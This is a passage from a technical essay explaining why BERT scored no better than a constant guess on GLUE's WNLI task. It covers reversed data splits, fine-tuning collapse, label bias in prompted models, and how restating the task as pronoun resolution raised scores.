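This wasn't a controlled experiment, because SuperGLUE changed the task at the same time. A program now reads a sentence with one pronoun and one noun phrase marked, and decides whether the pronoun refers to that phrase. The training set also shrank slightly, to 554 items. BERT didn't beat the constant guess even with the new split and format, but the old split may still have hurt performance, since a model might need both a sound split and more training data.

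The repair may also have been incomplete. The two Jim and Kevin premises are different sentences, so a rule against shared sentences would allow one in training and the other in development. Both could have "Kevin" as the marked phrase, with opposite labels. The paper doesn't say whether twins stayed in the same split.

### An experiment with separated twins

Hong and Bennett (2020), in *Tackling Domain-Specific Winograd Schemas with Knowledge-Based Reasoning and Machine Learning*, happened to test the effect of separating twins. Among the sentences about thanking in WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 Winograd-style sentences, they found 80 that formed twin pairs. In one experiment they put one twin from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and in a second they kept each pair together. Both experiments had 40 training sentences and 40 test sentences. They tested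 a version of BERT already trained on pronoun problems, with and without further training on the 40 training sentences.

| | Twins separated | Twins together |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without the further training | 28 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| BERT with the further training | 19 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Hand-written rules | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

BERT gave nine fewer correct answers after training on the other halves of the test twins, and one fewer after training on unrelated pairs. Hong and Bennett conclude that BERT tends to repeat the answer it learned for a similar sentence, which is wrong when the sentence is a twin. Their result supports the idea that reversed twins can erase ability a model already has, because this model had been right 70% of the time before the extra training.

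The experiment is small. If we treat the scores of 28 and 19 as from separate samples, they differ by 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual threshold for significance. The two experiments also used different test sentences. But the score dropped, as expected, and the drop nearly disappears when the twins stay together.

Separating twins can also make a system look better, as the last row of the table shows. Hong and Bennett's rule-based program works out who owes thanks to whom, using rules they wrote by hand from the training sentences. A rule written for one twin often applies to the other as well, since the program takes the changed word into account. The program scored 72.5% with the twins separated and only 37.5% with them together. A developer who separated the twins would have rated it far above the fine-tuned BERT, but it ranks below BERT when the twins are kept together. Keeping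 twins together is therefore necessary even when no score is suspiciously low.

### Deliberately adversarial data

The GLUE paper calls WNLI's development set "adversarial" but attributes the overlap to "a data quirk". Other researchers use the word for tests made difficult on purpose. In Levesque's sense, no program should be able to answer the questions with simple tricks, a standard Potts says WNLI doesn't meet. For Potts, an adversarial evaluation is a new test set of examples that its creator expects to be hard, given a particular system and the data behind it.

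One way to make such a test is to alter existing items. Potts describes a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage in SQuAD, a reading test. The added sentence doesn't change the right answer, so a careful reader should do as well as before. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII (John Elway). When Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. The system that had led on the original passages fell from 81.1 to 39.4, and from first place to fifth.

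Another way is to let people search for a model's mistakes. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave writers a passage and a target label, and asked them for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a particular model would misclassify. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round, or ten in later ones. Other people then checked the labels. The development and test sets contain only checked items that the model had misclassified.

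The first round's model, a version of BERT, scored 0.0% on that round's test set, where chance is 33% because the three labels are equally common. It scored zero because the test set kept only items it had got wrong. Across all the hypotheses written in that round, only 18% produced a confirmed mistake. RoBERTa, a stronger model with similar training data, scored 47.6% on the same items. In the second and third rounds, writers tested each attempt on a model drawn at random from a group of RoBERTa models. The other models in the group didn't necessarily make the same mistakes, so the scores on those rounds were 19.3% and 20.4% rather than zero.

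Accuracy well below chance therefore has different causes in the two datasets, and further training has opposite effects. When Nie and colleagues added the first round's training examples, BERT's accuracy on that round's test set rose from 0.0% to 44.2%. Adding the second round's examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the second round's test set from 19.3% to 44.3%. The new examples helped because they were difficult in the same ways as the test items and had consistent labels. On WNLI, a model that learns the training examples more thoroughly scores worse on the development set.

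### Finding and repairing a reversed split

The first thing to check after a score far below chance is the model's accuracy on its training items. If that is also very low, the scoring program may have swapped the two labels. High training accuracy with very low development accuracy suggests that the model has memorised training items whose matches in the development data have the opposite label.

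The next step is to look for matches between the two sets. If the task has two inputs, each should be compared separately, after removing differences in capitals and punctuation. A search for identical premise–hypothesis pairs would find none of the overlaps in the Jim and Kevin table. For each match, the developer should record whether the labels agree. Memorising training examples will make a model look more skilled than it is if the labels mostly agree, and less skilled if they mostly disagree.

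Finding twins requires a looser search, for sentences that differ by only a few words. Some related items differ by more, such as two WNLI premises that begin with the same sentence about foxes attacking chickens, where one continues "They have gotten very bold" and the other "I shall have to kill them." A developer can catch such cases by sorting the items by similarity and reading the borderline ones, which wouldn't take long with 706 pairs.

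To estimate how much the matches matter, a simple program can then give each development item the label of the most similar training item. If the program scores far below chance, the split is reversed. If it scores far above chance, a model may be able to do well by copying training labels, and the developer should look for matching items with the same label.

The developer can repair the split by putting all versions of a schema into one group and assigning whole groups to training or development. With four pairs per schema, 71 development pairs would come from only about 18 schemas, so the score would depend heavily on which schemas were chosen. It is better to repeat the split several times, train a new model each time, and average the results.

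The retest should change only the split and keep the model, training settings and task format the same. If the development score rises from 11% to about 50%, the old split caused the very low score, but the model still shows no sign that it can resolve the pronouns. A score well above the constant guess on the new development sets would mean that the old split had hidden some ability. The developer should then use the new split to choose the stopping point and settings again before returning to the test set, because choices made on the old split may have favoured models that had learned very little.

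## Checking whether training collapsed into one constant answer

A model can score near the constant guess by giving varied answers and getting many wrong, or by giving every item the same answer. The recurrent networks in the pretraining comparison gave varied answers to the WNLI development pairs, and most were wrong. BERT's answers in the same comparison seem to have hardly varied.

### Recognising a constant answer

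The development set has 40 pairs with one label and 31 with the other. A model that gives the same answer to all 71 can therefore score only 56.3% (40/71) or 43.7% (31/71). Wang and colleagues report 18 development scores for BERT, one for plain BERT and 17 for versions first given extra training on other data. Nine of the scores are 56.3% and seven are 43.7%. The other two are 50.7% and 45.1%, and a score of 45.1% means just one more correct answer than 43.7%.

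The paper reports scores rather than individual answers, so the collapse is inferred from the scores. A single score of 40 or 31 correct pairs would be weak evidence, because a model guessing by coin toss gets one of those scores about 11% of the time. But if 18 models guessed this way independently, the probability of 16 or more getting one of those scores would be less than one in a trillion. Only three of the 38 scores for recurrent networks are 40 or 31, which is about what chance would produce.

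The test scores also fit a constant answer, which would score either 65.1% or 34.9% (51/146) on the test set. The BERT model trained first on MNLI, GLUE's largest inference task, scored 56.3% on the development set and 65.1% on the test set. The one trained first on all the GLUE tasks scored 43.7% and 34.9%. If "not entailment" is the more common label in both sets, the first model labeled every example "not entailment" and the second labeled every example "entailment".

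The 34.9% is the more informative of the two test scores, since no developer would choose the rarer label on purpose. It is also a little odd, because Wang and colleagues substituted the most common label for weak models' answers, which should have produced 65.1%. Either they submitted this model's own answers or they substituted the wrong label.

A developer who has the answers can skip this detective work and draw up a confusion matrix, which counts items by their correct label and by the model's answer. Here are two imaginary models that both get 40 of the 71 development pairs right:

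| Correct label | Constant model: "entailment" / "not entailment" | Varied model: "entailment" / "not entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| "entailment" (31 pairs) | 0 / 31 | 18 / 13 |
| "not entailment" (40 pairs) | 0 / 40 | 18 / 22 |

The constant model never answers "entailment". Counting its answers is enough to detect this, so the check also works on a test set with hidden labels.

For models that give nearly the same answer every time, *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a study of emotion recognition, uses a baseline computed from how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives answer i with frequency p_i, and i is correct with frequency q_i, then answering at random with the same frequencies would score the sum of p_i × q_i. For a constant model, this baseline equals the model's actual score. A model that answers "not entailment" on 90% of WNLI's test pairs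 has a baseline of 62.1%, and only accuracy above that can come from reading the pairs.

### Fine-tuning runs that fail

The larger BERT has 340 million weights, and fine-tuning adds an output layer with 2,048 more, which start as small random numbers. At first the model gives nearly the same probabilities to every item, so if one label is slightly more probable, the model can predict it for all of them. Training should then make the probabilities differ between items, but sometimes it doesn't.

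Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only two random seeds. One seed set the starting weights of the output layer and the other set the order of the training examples. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, which have between 2,500 and 8,600 training examples, some runs scored close to the constant guess. The two seeds affected results about equally. The best RTE run reached 77.3%, about seven points above published results for the same model. A developer who trains once and gets the constant guess's score may therefore just have used a bad seed. Failed runs can often be spotted early, on CoLA by halfway through the first pass over the data, so trying several seeds and stopping the bad runs takes fairly little compute.

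Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, call a run failed if it ends at or below the constant guess's score. In ten failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.693, which is the loss of a model that gives each of two labels a probability of 50%. These models hadn't learned even their training examples, which counts against a popular explanation that runs fail because BERT forgets its pretraining as it learns the new task. In one failed run they examined closely, the gradients (which determine how each weight changes) were large in the top layers and almost vanished in the lower ones. In a successful run, the gradients were also small at first but began to grow after about 70 steps.

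Much of the trouble comes from a shortcut in Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each update. Both averages start at zero, so both are too low early on. The average of the squares catches up much more slowly, which makes the early updates too large. The original algorithm corrects for this by multiplying the update at step t by

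√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t).

BERT's developers left the correction out. By this formula, the uncorrected updates are more than six times too large at step 10 and still three times too large at step 120. Three passes over WNLI's 634 pairs, in batches of 16, take only 120 steps. On a large task such as MNLI, most of the training happens after the error has faded.

*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the correction with 50 seeds on each of four small tasks. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. Results varied far less from seed to seed when the correction was used.

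Mosbach and colleagues fixed this by restoring the correction to Adam and training for 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 seeds, this raised BERT's average accuracy on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3%. A constant guess scores 53%. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting BERT's top few layers to random values also helps. With 1,000 examples from MNLI, which has three possible labels, average accuracy was 52.2% after the usual three passes, 66.4% with reset layers and 67.5% with longer training, all using the corrected Adam.

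This diagnosis may not explain the WNLI scores. Wang and colleagues did train BERT with its original optimiser, and their toolkit, jiant, is among those that Zhang and colleagues list as omitting the correction. But Wang and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT, on which Mosbach and colleagues saw no failed runs. The same 18 versions of BERT also scored between 54.9% and 76.9% on RTE, all above the constant guess. If the optimiser were enough to cause a collapse, some of them should have collapsed on RTE too.

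The reversed split could also have led to the same scores by causing early stopping to keep a checkpoint from when the model was still giving one answer to everything. The training loss would distinguish the two explanations. If it stayed near 0.693, the model never learned, but if it fell well below that, the model learned something after the checkpoint that early stopping kept.

### Whether too few examples explain WNLI

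WNLI's small training set is the obvious suspect, and Nangia and Bowman tested it by making the other tasks small too. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on at most 500 examples per task:

| Task | Constant guess | BERT, up to 500 examples | BERT, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | about 51 | 88.1 | 94.9 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | about 50 | 85.7 | 92.7 |
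| RTE (inference) | about 53 | 61.5 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

(The first three constant-guess figures are for development sets, and the BERT scores are for test sets.)

Five hundred training examples were enough for BERT to beat the constant guess easily on film reviews and QNLI, and by a modest margin on RTE, so a small training set can't fully explain the WNLI result. The WNLI score gives little further evidence, because exactly 65.1% could come from either a collapsed model or a majority-class submission.

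Mosbach and colleagues separated the effect of having few examples from the effect of training for few steps. They cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds. After three passes through the smaller datasets, many more runs failed than with the full data. When they instead trained for as many steps as the full data would have taken, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI and only one failed on CoLA, though the models still scored lower than with the full data. This suggests that small datasets cause collapse mainly because training ends too soon, which a developer can fix without collecting more data.

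The content of the examples also matters. A film review's sentiment is often clear from a single word like "dull", and a few hundred examples can be enough to train BERT to use what it learned about such words in pretraining. Nangia and Bowman suggest that BERT still does well on QNLI with few examples partly because the task's text comes from Wikipedia, which was in BERT's pretraining data. WNLI's schemas are designed to exclude simple cues, and Nangia and Bowman attribute the task's difficulty to this lack of cues combined with the small number of examples.

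The structure of a schema makes the start of training especially unpromising. Suppose the training set contains all four pairs about Jim and Kevin, and the same simple model adds a premise number (a or b) to a hypothesis number (c or d). The totals should be positive for the two "entailment" pairs, a + c and b + d, and negative for the other two, a + d and b + c. But (a + c) + (b + d) equals (a + d) + (b + c), so improving the total for one pair worsens the totals for others by at least as much overall. Compared with a total of zero, a wrong answer raises the usual training loss more than an equally confident right answer lowers it, so this model does best by giving every pair a total of zero, for a loss of exactly ln 2.

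So a model gains nothing by moving away from 50–50 until it starts to combine premise and hypothesis in some richer way. Models can get past this point, as the recurrent networks did by memorising, but the difficulty suggests why BERT could collapse on WNLI with settings that worked on RTE. It would also explain why the collapsed models divided almost evenly between the two answers, since balanced training labels give no reason to prefer either.

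### The same failure in prompted models

Developers now often use language models without fine-tuning. They put a few labelled examples in the prompt, followed by the new item, and the model continues the text with a label. The model can still give every item the same label, even though there is no new output layer to train and no optimiser that could fail.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, tended to repeat whichever label was most common in the prompt, which they call majority-label bias. It also favoured the label nearest the end of the prompt. When given three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. GPT-3 favoured label words that are common in ordinary text too. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it answered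 "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

A model that gives one answer too often can still be able to tell the items apart. With one prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive, but its probabilities still ranked them well. Raising the cutoff for "positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues corrected the skew without labelled data. They replace the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and see what the model predicts. If it gives "positive" 61.8%, they divide later "positive" probabilities by 0.618 and "negative" ones by 0.382. This raised accuracy by up to 30 points. The correction would not help a fine-tuned model that had learned nothing about the items.

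### Whether current models still do it

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, found that skewed examples had less effect on larger models and on those trained to follow instructions. But the bias hasn't disappeared. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet photographs of skin lesions, and all three predicted cancer more often as the share of cancerous examples in the prompt rose. This shift can be reasonable if the examples reflect how common cancer is among the new cases, but harmful if they don't.

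GPT-4o came very close to repeating the WNLI tie in an experiment from *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026). The model read students' conversations with an AI, along with some labelled examples, and sorted the students into two learning styles. It classified 112 of 114 students correctly in the larger group and 0 of 39 in the smaller, for an accuracy of 73.2%. Always guessing the larger group would have scored 74.5%. The confusion matrix shows that the model's answers collapsed almost entirely into one class, but it doesn't show why. The conversations may contain few signs of a student's learning style.

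The bias also affects models that grade other models. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge to accept or reject another model's answers to questions about videos. People accepted 56.5% of a sample of 200 answers. With three "yes" examples and one "no" in its prompt, the judge accepted 86.0% of the same answers. With one "yes" and three "no", it accepted 58.0%, so the opposite skew made little difference. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already leaned towards "yes". They tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the "yes" set also had a different mix of questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

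Balancing the examples doesn't always prevent collapse. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters, including Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, on balanced prompts and balanced test items. In one set of trials, they kept the film reviews the same and changed only the labels for positive and negative. With "strong" and "weak", all five models gave a reasonable mix of answers. With "kind" and "cruel", four of the five answered "kind" at least 99% of the time.

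Guo and Yuan then checked whether the collapsed models could still tell the items apart. They subtracted each model's average preference for one label over the other, measured across the whole test batch. This restored a balanced mix of answers in all 45 collapsed cases, but it restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the model's preferences carried no information about the items. Zhao and colleagues' "N/A" method repaired 16 of the 45.

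Some larger commercial models overuse one label because the prompt leaves the labels unclear. In *Augur* (2026), a study of predicted reactions to product and policy changes, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 answered "mitigate" for 33 to 36 of 50 cases, when it was right for only 10. Adding definitions of the labels cut that count to 16 to 19 and raised accuracy by 24 to 34 points. A developer should define the labels, try other label words, and change the mix and order of the examples before blaming a prompted model for a near-constant answer.

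## Restating the task so that the same model passes 65.1%

BERT learned in pretraining to fill in missing words, but WNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. In 2019 several groups turned WNLI's sentence pairs back into questions about which noun a pronoun stands for, and BERT then beat the majority-class guess. Their results help show how much the model, the training data and the task format each contributed to BERT's 65.1% tie with that guess.

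### The dispute over WNLI

Devlin and colleagues call WNLI "problematic" in a note under the main results table of the BERT paper, and say in the appendix that they left it out partly "to be fair to OpenAI GPT". BERT's entry for WNLI was just the majority-class guess, which had beaten every trained system, so counting the task would have given BERT credit for something it hadn't attempted.

Nangia and Bowman (one of GLUE's creators) objected in May 2019 that several papers, including the BERT paper, excused their poor scores by asserting that the task was broken. Experts had written and vetted the schemas, and people scored higher on WNLI than on most other GLUE tasks. Nangia and Bowman concluded that tasks with few training examples and no simple cues were a "serious (and sometimes unacknowledged) blind spot" for neural networks.

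The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The reversed split is a good reason to ignore WNLI's development scores, and researchers still do. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), a paper on training algorithms, describes leaving WNLI out of GLUE results as standard for this reason. But the split is a poor explanation for a low test score, because the test sentences are new. The human score also doesn't rule out the format as a cause, since people can turn a premise and a hypothesis back into a question about a pronoun without help, and a model may not.

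### Asking BERT for the missing noun

Kocijan and colleagues did this conversion for the model. Their program finds the pronoun and the candidate by matching the hypothesis against the premise, and treats all the other nouns in the sentence as rival candidates. It replaces the pronoun with a mask and uses BERT to compute each candidate's probability in that position. For a candidate made of several word pieces, it uses one mask per piece and averages the pieces' log-probabilities. It answers "entailment" only if the hypothesis contains the most probable candidate.

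This format needs no new output layer, because BERT already has one for predicting masked words. It also makes the model compare nouns with each other instead of accepting or rejecting each one alone.

With no further training, the larger BERT scored 65.8% on WNLI's test set, getting 96 pairs right against 95 for the constant guess. Although the scores are nearly equal, BERT was now choosing what each pronoun referred to. If the pairs come from 51 sentences, as estimated earlier, and BERT always chose one of WNLI's own candidates, it correctly resolved 26 of the 51 pronouns, well above what random picking would achieve.

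The result on WSC273, the original public collection of 273 Winograd problems, is firmer evidence. The same BERT, without fine-tuning, resolved 61.9% of them, almost four standard errors above the 50% expected from random guessing. So pretraining gave BERT some ability to resolve pronouns (or at least to exploit word associations) that its scores in WNLI's format did not reflect.

### Training BERT on other pronoun problems

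Kocijan and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT in the new format. For a sentence s with a correct candidate c₁ and a wrong one c₂, their loss is

L = −log P(c₁|s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂|s) − log P(c₁|s) + β).

The first term falls as the right noun becomes more probable. The second penalizes ranking the two nouns badly. With β = 0.2, this penalty is zero once the right noun is at least 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22). The weight α was 20, the largest value tried.

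In the sentence where the trophy is too big for the suitcase, if BERT gives "trophy" a probability of 0.10 and "suitcase" 0.12, the first term is 2.30 and the penalty is 7.65. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the first term only slightly, to 2.12, but reduces the penalty to 0.35. Training therefore mostly changes which candidate BERT ranks higher.

Comparing candidates also prevents one kind of error caused by memorised examples. If a model has learned to associate the premise "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset" with the label "not entailment", it will lower its scores for Jim and Kevin by the same amount, so the association cannot affect the choice. An association with the hypothesis "Kevin was so upset" would still bias the choice, because it would change only Kevin's score.

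The training data came from two sources. One was a set of 1,322 hand-written pronoun problems by Rahman and Ng, which are easier than true Winograd schemas. Kocijan and colleagues removed six that reappear in WSC273. The other was Wikipedia, where they looked for sentences that use the same noun twice, masked the second use, and took the other nouns in the sentence as wrong answers. In one example, Assia had an abortion soon after someone's death, and the model must choose whether Plath or Assia died. This method produced about 130 million examples, of which they kept 2.4 million. They checked 200 by hand and judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy, 8.5% impossible to answer and 1% parsing errors.

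Kocijan and colleagues avoided WNLI's own training and development pairs. Some of these pairs share premises, and the sets begin to overlap once the pairs are restated. The pairs also overlap heavily with WSC273, which the team was using as a second test.

| Further training for the larger BERT | WNLI test set | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 71.2% | 61.9% |
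| Pronoun problems | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Both | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The pronoun problems improved results on both tests, by nine pairs on WNLI and 26 items on WSC273. The Wikipedia sentences alone improved them by eight pairs on WNLI but not at all on WSC273, the larger test, so their benefit is doubtful.

Twins in the training data may also have mattered. Kocijan and colleagues started from the Wikipedia-trained model and trained it on half of the pronoun problems, chosen in two ways. BERT scored 70.3% on WSC273 when that half consisted of complete pairs, and 66.3% when it had only one problem from each pair. Twins seem to be useful when both are in the training set, even though they caused much trouble when WNLI's split separated them.

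These experiments don't fully separate the effects of the format and the extra data, because Kocijan and colleagues didn't train BERT on the same pronoun problems written as premise–hypothesis pairs. But the 65.8% result shows that the new format alone did not put BERT clearly ahead of 65.1%.

### One trained model as classifier and ranker

A cleaner test of the format is to keep a trained model fixed and change only how it turns scores into answers. *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019) did this with a model built on the larger BERT. The model averages two scores for each candidate: the masked-word probability that Kocijan and colleagues used, and a measure of how well BERT's vector for the candidate matches its vector for the pronoun.

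The model can be used as a classifier, which accepts any candidate whose score passes a threshold, or as a ranker, which selects the highest-scoring candidate for each pronoun. On WNLI's 705 training and development pairs, which He and colleagues used only for development, the classifier scored 74.6% and the ranker 77.1%.

The ranker can do better than the classifier with the same scores. Suppose a model gives the trophy a score of 0.45 and the suitcase 0.30, and the classifier's threshold is 0.5. The classifier rejects both and gets one of the two pairs wrong. The ranker picks the trophy and gets both right.

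On the test set, a single hybrid model scored 83.6%, and a majority vote over predictions from six stages of training scored 89.0%, or 130 of 146 pairs. These scores came from the same pretrained BERT that had tied with the constant guess, plus the pronoun problems by Rahman and Ng. Pretraining had therefore not set a ceiling near 65.1%. (He and colleagues list lower WNLI scores for the BERT models of Kocijan and colleagues than the original paper does, 71.9% instead of 74.7% for the best one, so gains calculated from their table are larger.)

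Their conversion also gives the model information that a single WNLI pair lacks. One premise describes a cookstove warming a kitchen and adds that "the lamplight made it seem even warmer". WNLI pairs this premise with three hypotheses, which replace "it" with the cookstove, the kitchen and the lamplight. He and colleagues combine the three pairs into one question with three choices, so the model can use the fact that only one is right. The third choice is easy to eliminate because the lamplight would be making itself seem warmer.

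### Six formats for the same task

SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd task uses the same collection of sentences as WNLI. The best score on it jumped from 64% to 89% in 2019 with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but far more pretraining. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) suspected that much of the jump came from a change in the task's format, which RoBERTa's developers had also made.

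Liu and colleagues compared six formats, ranging from SuperGLUE's to RoBERTa's. For each one, they trained 60 models with randomly chosen settings and seeds, then submitted the combined answers of the best five to the test server. The table gives the results for RoBERTa.

| What the model learns to do | How it answers | Test accuracy | Spread of development scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
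| Judge one marked noun phrase against a marked pronoun (SuperGLUE's format) | Yes or no | 80% | 4 |
| Judge a sentence with one candidate in place of the pronoun | Yes or no | 67% | 5 |
| The same | Best candidate | 86% | 6 |
| The same, but training on all of a sentence's candidates together | Best candidate | 77% | 8 |
| The same, with the candidates competing for a total probability of one | Best candidate | 77% | 7 |
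| Predict the noun behind a mask with the pretrained output layer (RoBERTa's format) | Best candidate | 86% | 2 |

The second row is the closest to WNLI, because the model sees a sentence with a substituted noun and accepts or rejects it. Even RoBERTa, with 60 attempts and the best five combined, scored only 67% in this format, or 98 correct answers out of 146, three more than the constant guess. The same pretrained model scored 86% on the same items in two other formats, which is the strongest evidence I know of that WNLI's format hid the model's ability.

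The second and third rows use the same training and differ in how the model answers, and their scores are 19 points apart. He and colleagues found a gap of only 2.5 points from a similar change, and Liu and colleagues themselves put the gain at 6 points in their text. The lower figures are probably a better guide, because the 19-point gap comes from one small test set and the scores don't rise steadily down the table, as they would if each change reliably helped. Liu and colleagues regard the spread of development scores as more informative than the test scores.

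On the development set, moving from SuperGLUE's format to RoBERTa's raised accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. On the test set, RoBERTa gained only 6 points, probably because the test scores use the best five runs and so leave out the many poor runs in SuperGLUE's format. RoBERTa's format gave good results far more consistently, perhaps because it keeps the pretrained output layer. BERT's scores remained unstable even with its own pretrained layer.

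Supplying candidates makes the comparison harder to interpret. SuperGLUE marks only one noun phrase per item, so developers who want the model to choose among several must find the others with separate software. Liu and colleagues warn that this step brings large gains "without significantly changing the reasoning ability of the model", because the model can get an item right by eliminating the alternatives. They recommend that benchmark designers publish the list of candidates or ban its use. On WinoGrande, where every item comes with exactly two candidates, they saw no benefit from changing only the answering rule.

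Choosing between nouns is still a legitimate way to set the task. Levesque and colleagues gave both candidates in the original challenge, so a format with a choice is closer to what they proposed than WNLI is. The mistake is to compare scores from different formats and attribute the whole difference to the model.

The model mattered too. In SuperGLUE's own format, RoBERTa scored 80% and BERT scored 64.3%. Some of that difference may come from RoBERTa's 60 attempts and combination of five runs, which SuperGLUE's BERT baseline may not have had. But RoBERTa also did better than BERT when Liu and colleagues gave both models the same format and number of attempts.

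### Later scores on WNLI and SuperGLUE WSC

By late July 2019, the leading GLUE entries scored around 90% on WNLI. *RoBERTa* (2019) lists 89.0% for its own model, an ensemble, and 90.4% for XLNet, a rival from the previous month. RoBERTa's developers found WNLI's original format "challenging to work with". They used SuperGLUE's version of the data, found extra candidates with software, and trained the model to rank them with the loss of Kocijan and colleagues. *XLNet* (2019) also used a special loss for WNLI. (RoBERTa's development score of 91.3% fits 95 of SuperGLUE's 104 development items and no whole number of WNLI's 71, so it seems to come from the repaired split.)

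RoBERTa's result suggests that a shortage of examples was not the main cause of the tie. Its developers added no outside pronoun data, and their method could learn only from items whose marked noun was correct. That left fewer than 277 examples, less than half of WNLI's training set, yet the model reached 89.0%. Nangia and Bowman were right that small tasks were hard for the models of the time, but a better model with a better format succeeded with even less data.

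A much larger training set was no substitute for these changes. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 85.6% on WNLI after training on WinoGrande, which has about 41,000 examples before filtering. That is lower than the 89.0%, but it doesn't show that the extra data did harm, because the format was different and the 89.0% came from an ensemble.

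In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied the training method of that name to the smaller BERT and to RoBERTa. The smaller BERT improved on RTE from 66.4% to 70.1%, but its WNLI score stayed at 65.1%, which may come from submitting the same answer for every example. For RoBERTa, they copied the restated data and the ranking method, which they call "tricks", and scored 89.0% on WNLI, the same as RoBERTa without FreeLB.

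*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, a Google model that answers every task by writing text. For WNLI, its developers put asterisks around the pronoun and trained the model to write the noun it refers to. In a sentence where city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, the right output is "The city councilmen". T5 does this without a list of candidates, so no outside software is needed to find them. Its developers trained it on the correct examples from SuperGLUE's training set and about 1,000 of Rahman and Ng's pronoun problems, but never on WNLI's own pairs.

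They also trained five sizes of T5 on the same data in the same format, so the differences in the next table come mainly from the model.

| T5's parameters | WNLI | SuperGLUE WSC | RTE (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 69.2% | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| 220 million | 78.8% | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| 770 million | 85.6% | 86.3% | 87.2% |
| 3 billion | 89.7% | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| 11 billion | 94.5% | 93.8% | 92.8% |

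The smallest T5 has less than a fifth as many parameters as the larger BERT, but it got 101 WNLI pairs right, six more than the constant guess. That lead is too small to prove much on its own. The 25-point rise from the smallest T5 to the largest is much harder to dismiss, and it shows that even with a workable format, a better model could score much higher.

The largest T5 came within two sentence pairs of the human score of 95.9% on WNLI. On SuperGLUE's version, people scored 100% and T5 scored 93.8%. Since the sentences are the same, WNLI's format may have lowered people's scores by a few points too, although differences between the two groups of people could also explain the gap between their scores.

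A year later, *DeBERTa* (2020) reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters was the first to pass the human average on SuperGLUE. That average covers eight tasks, so passing it doesn't show that the model reached human-level performance on the Winograd task.

All the WNLI methods in the 2020 review by Kocijan and colleagues, and in the later survey *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), turn the sentence pairs back into pronoun questions. The high scores on GLUE's leaderboard therefore come from WNLI's sentences and labels, but not its format. They don't show whether a model of that period could have passed the task as GLUE's designers set it.

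### RTE, where the format stayed the same

When GLUE appeared, RTE looked almost as hopeless as WNLI. The best systems scored about 56%, only a few points above always guessing the same label. By mid-2019 the best score was 86.3%, as Wang and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper. Nobody had to repair or restate the task, and SuperGLUE kept the same data and format.

Much of the gain came from pretraining. *RoBERTa* compares models fine-tuned only on RTE's own training set. On the development set, the larger BERT scored 70.4%, XLNet 83.8% and RoBERTa 86.6%. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, so the 16-point difference comes from the training method and the amount of training text.

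Extra labelled data also helped on RTE. RoBERTa's test entry started from a model already fine-tuned on the much larger MNLI, and it scored 88.2%. BigBird, which was trained on several GLUE tasks together, scored 85.1%, 15 points above BERT. MNLI seems to have been far less useful for WNLI, although both are inference tasks. In the earlier pretraining comparison, the BERT model trained on MNLI first still appeared to predict the same label for every WNLI pair.

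A score near the constant guess in 2018 could therefore mean either that a sound task needed better models, as RTE did, or that the task's format also made it harder for models. T5's results suggest that format was the main difference between RTE and WNLI. Once models had to answer WNLI with a noun, their WNLI scores rose with model size and stayed within two points of their RTE scores at every size.

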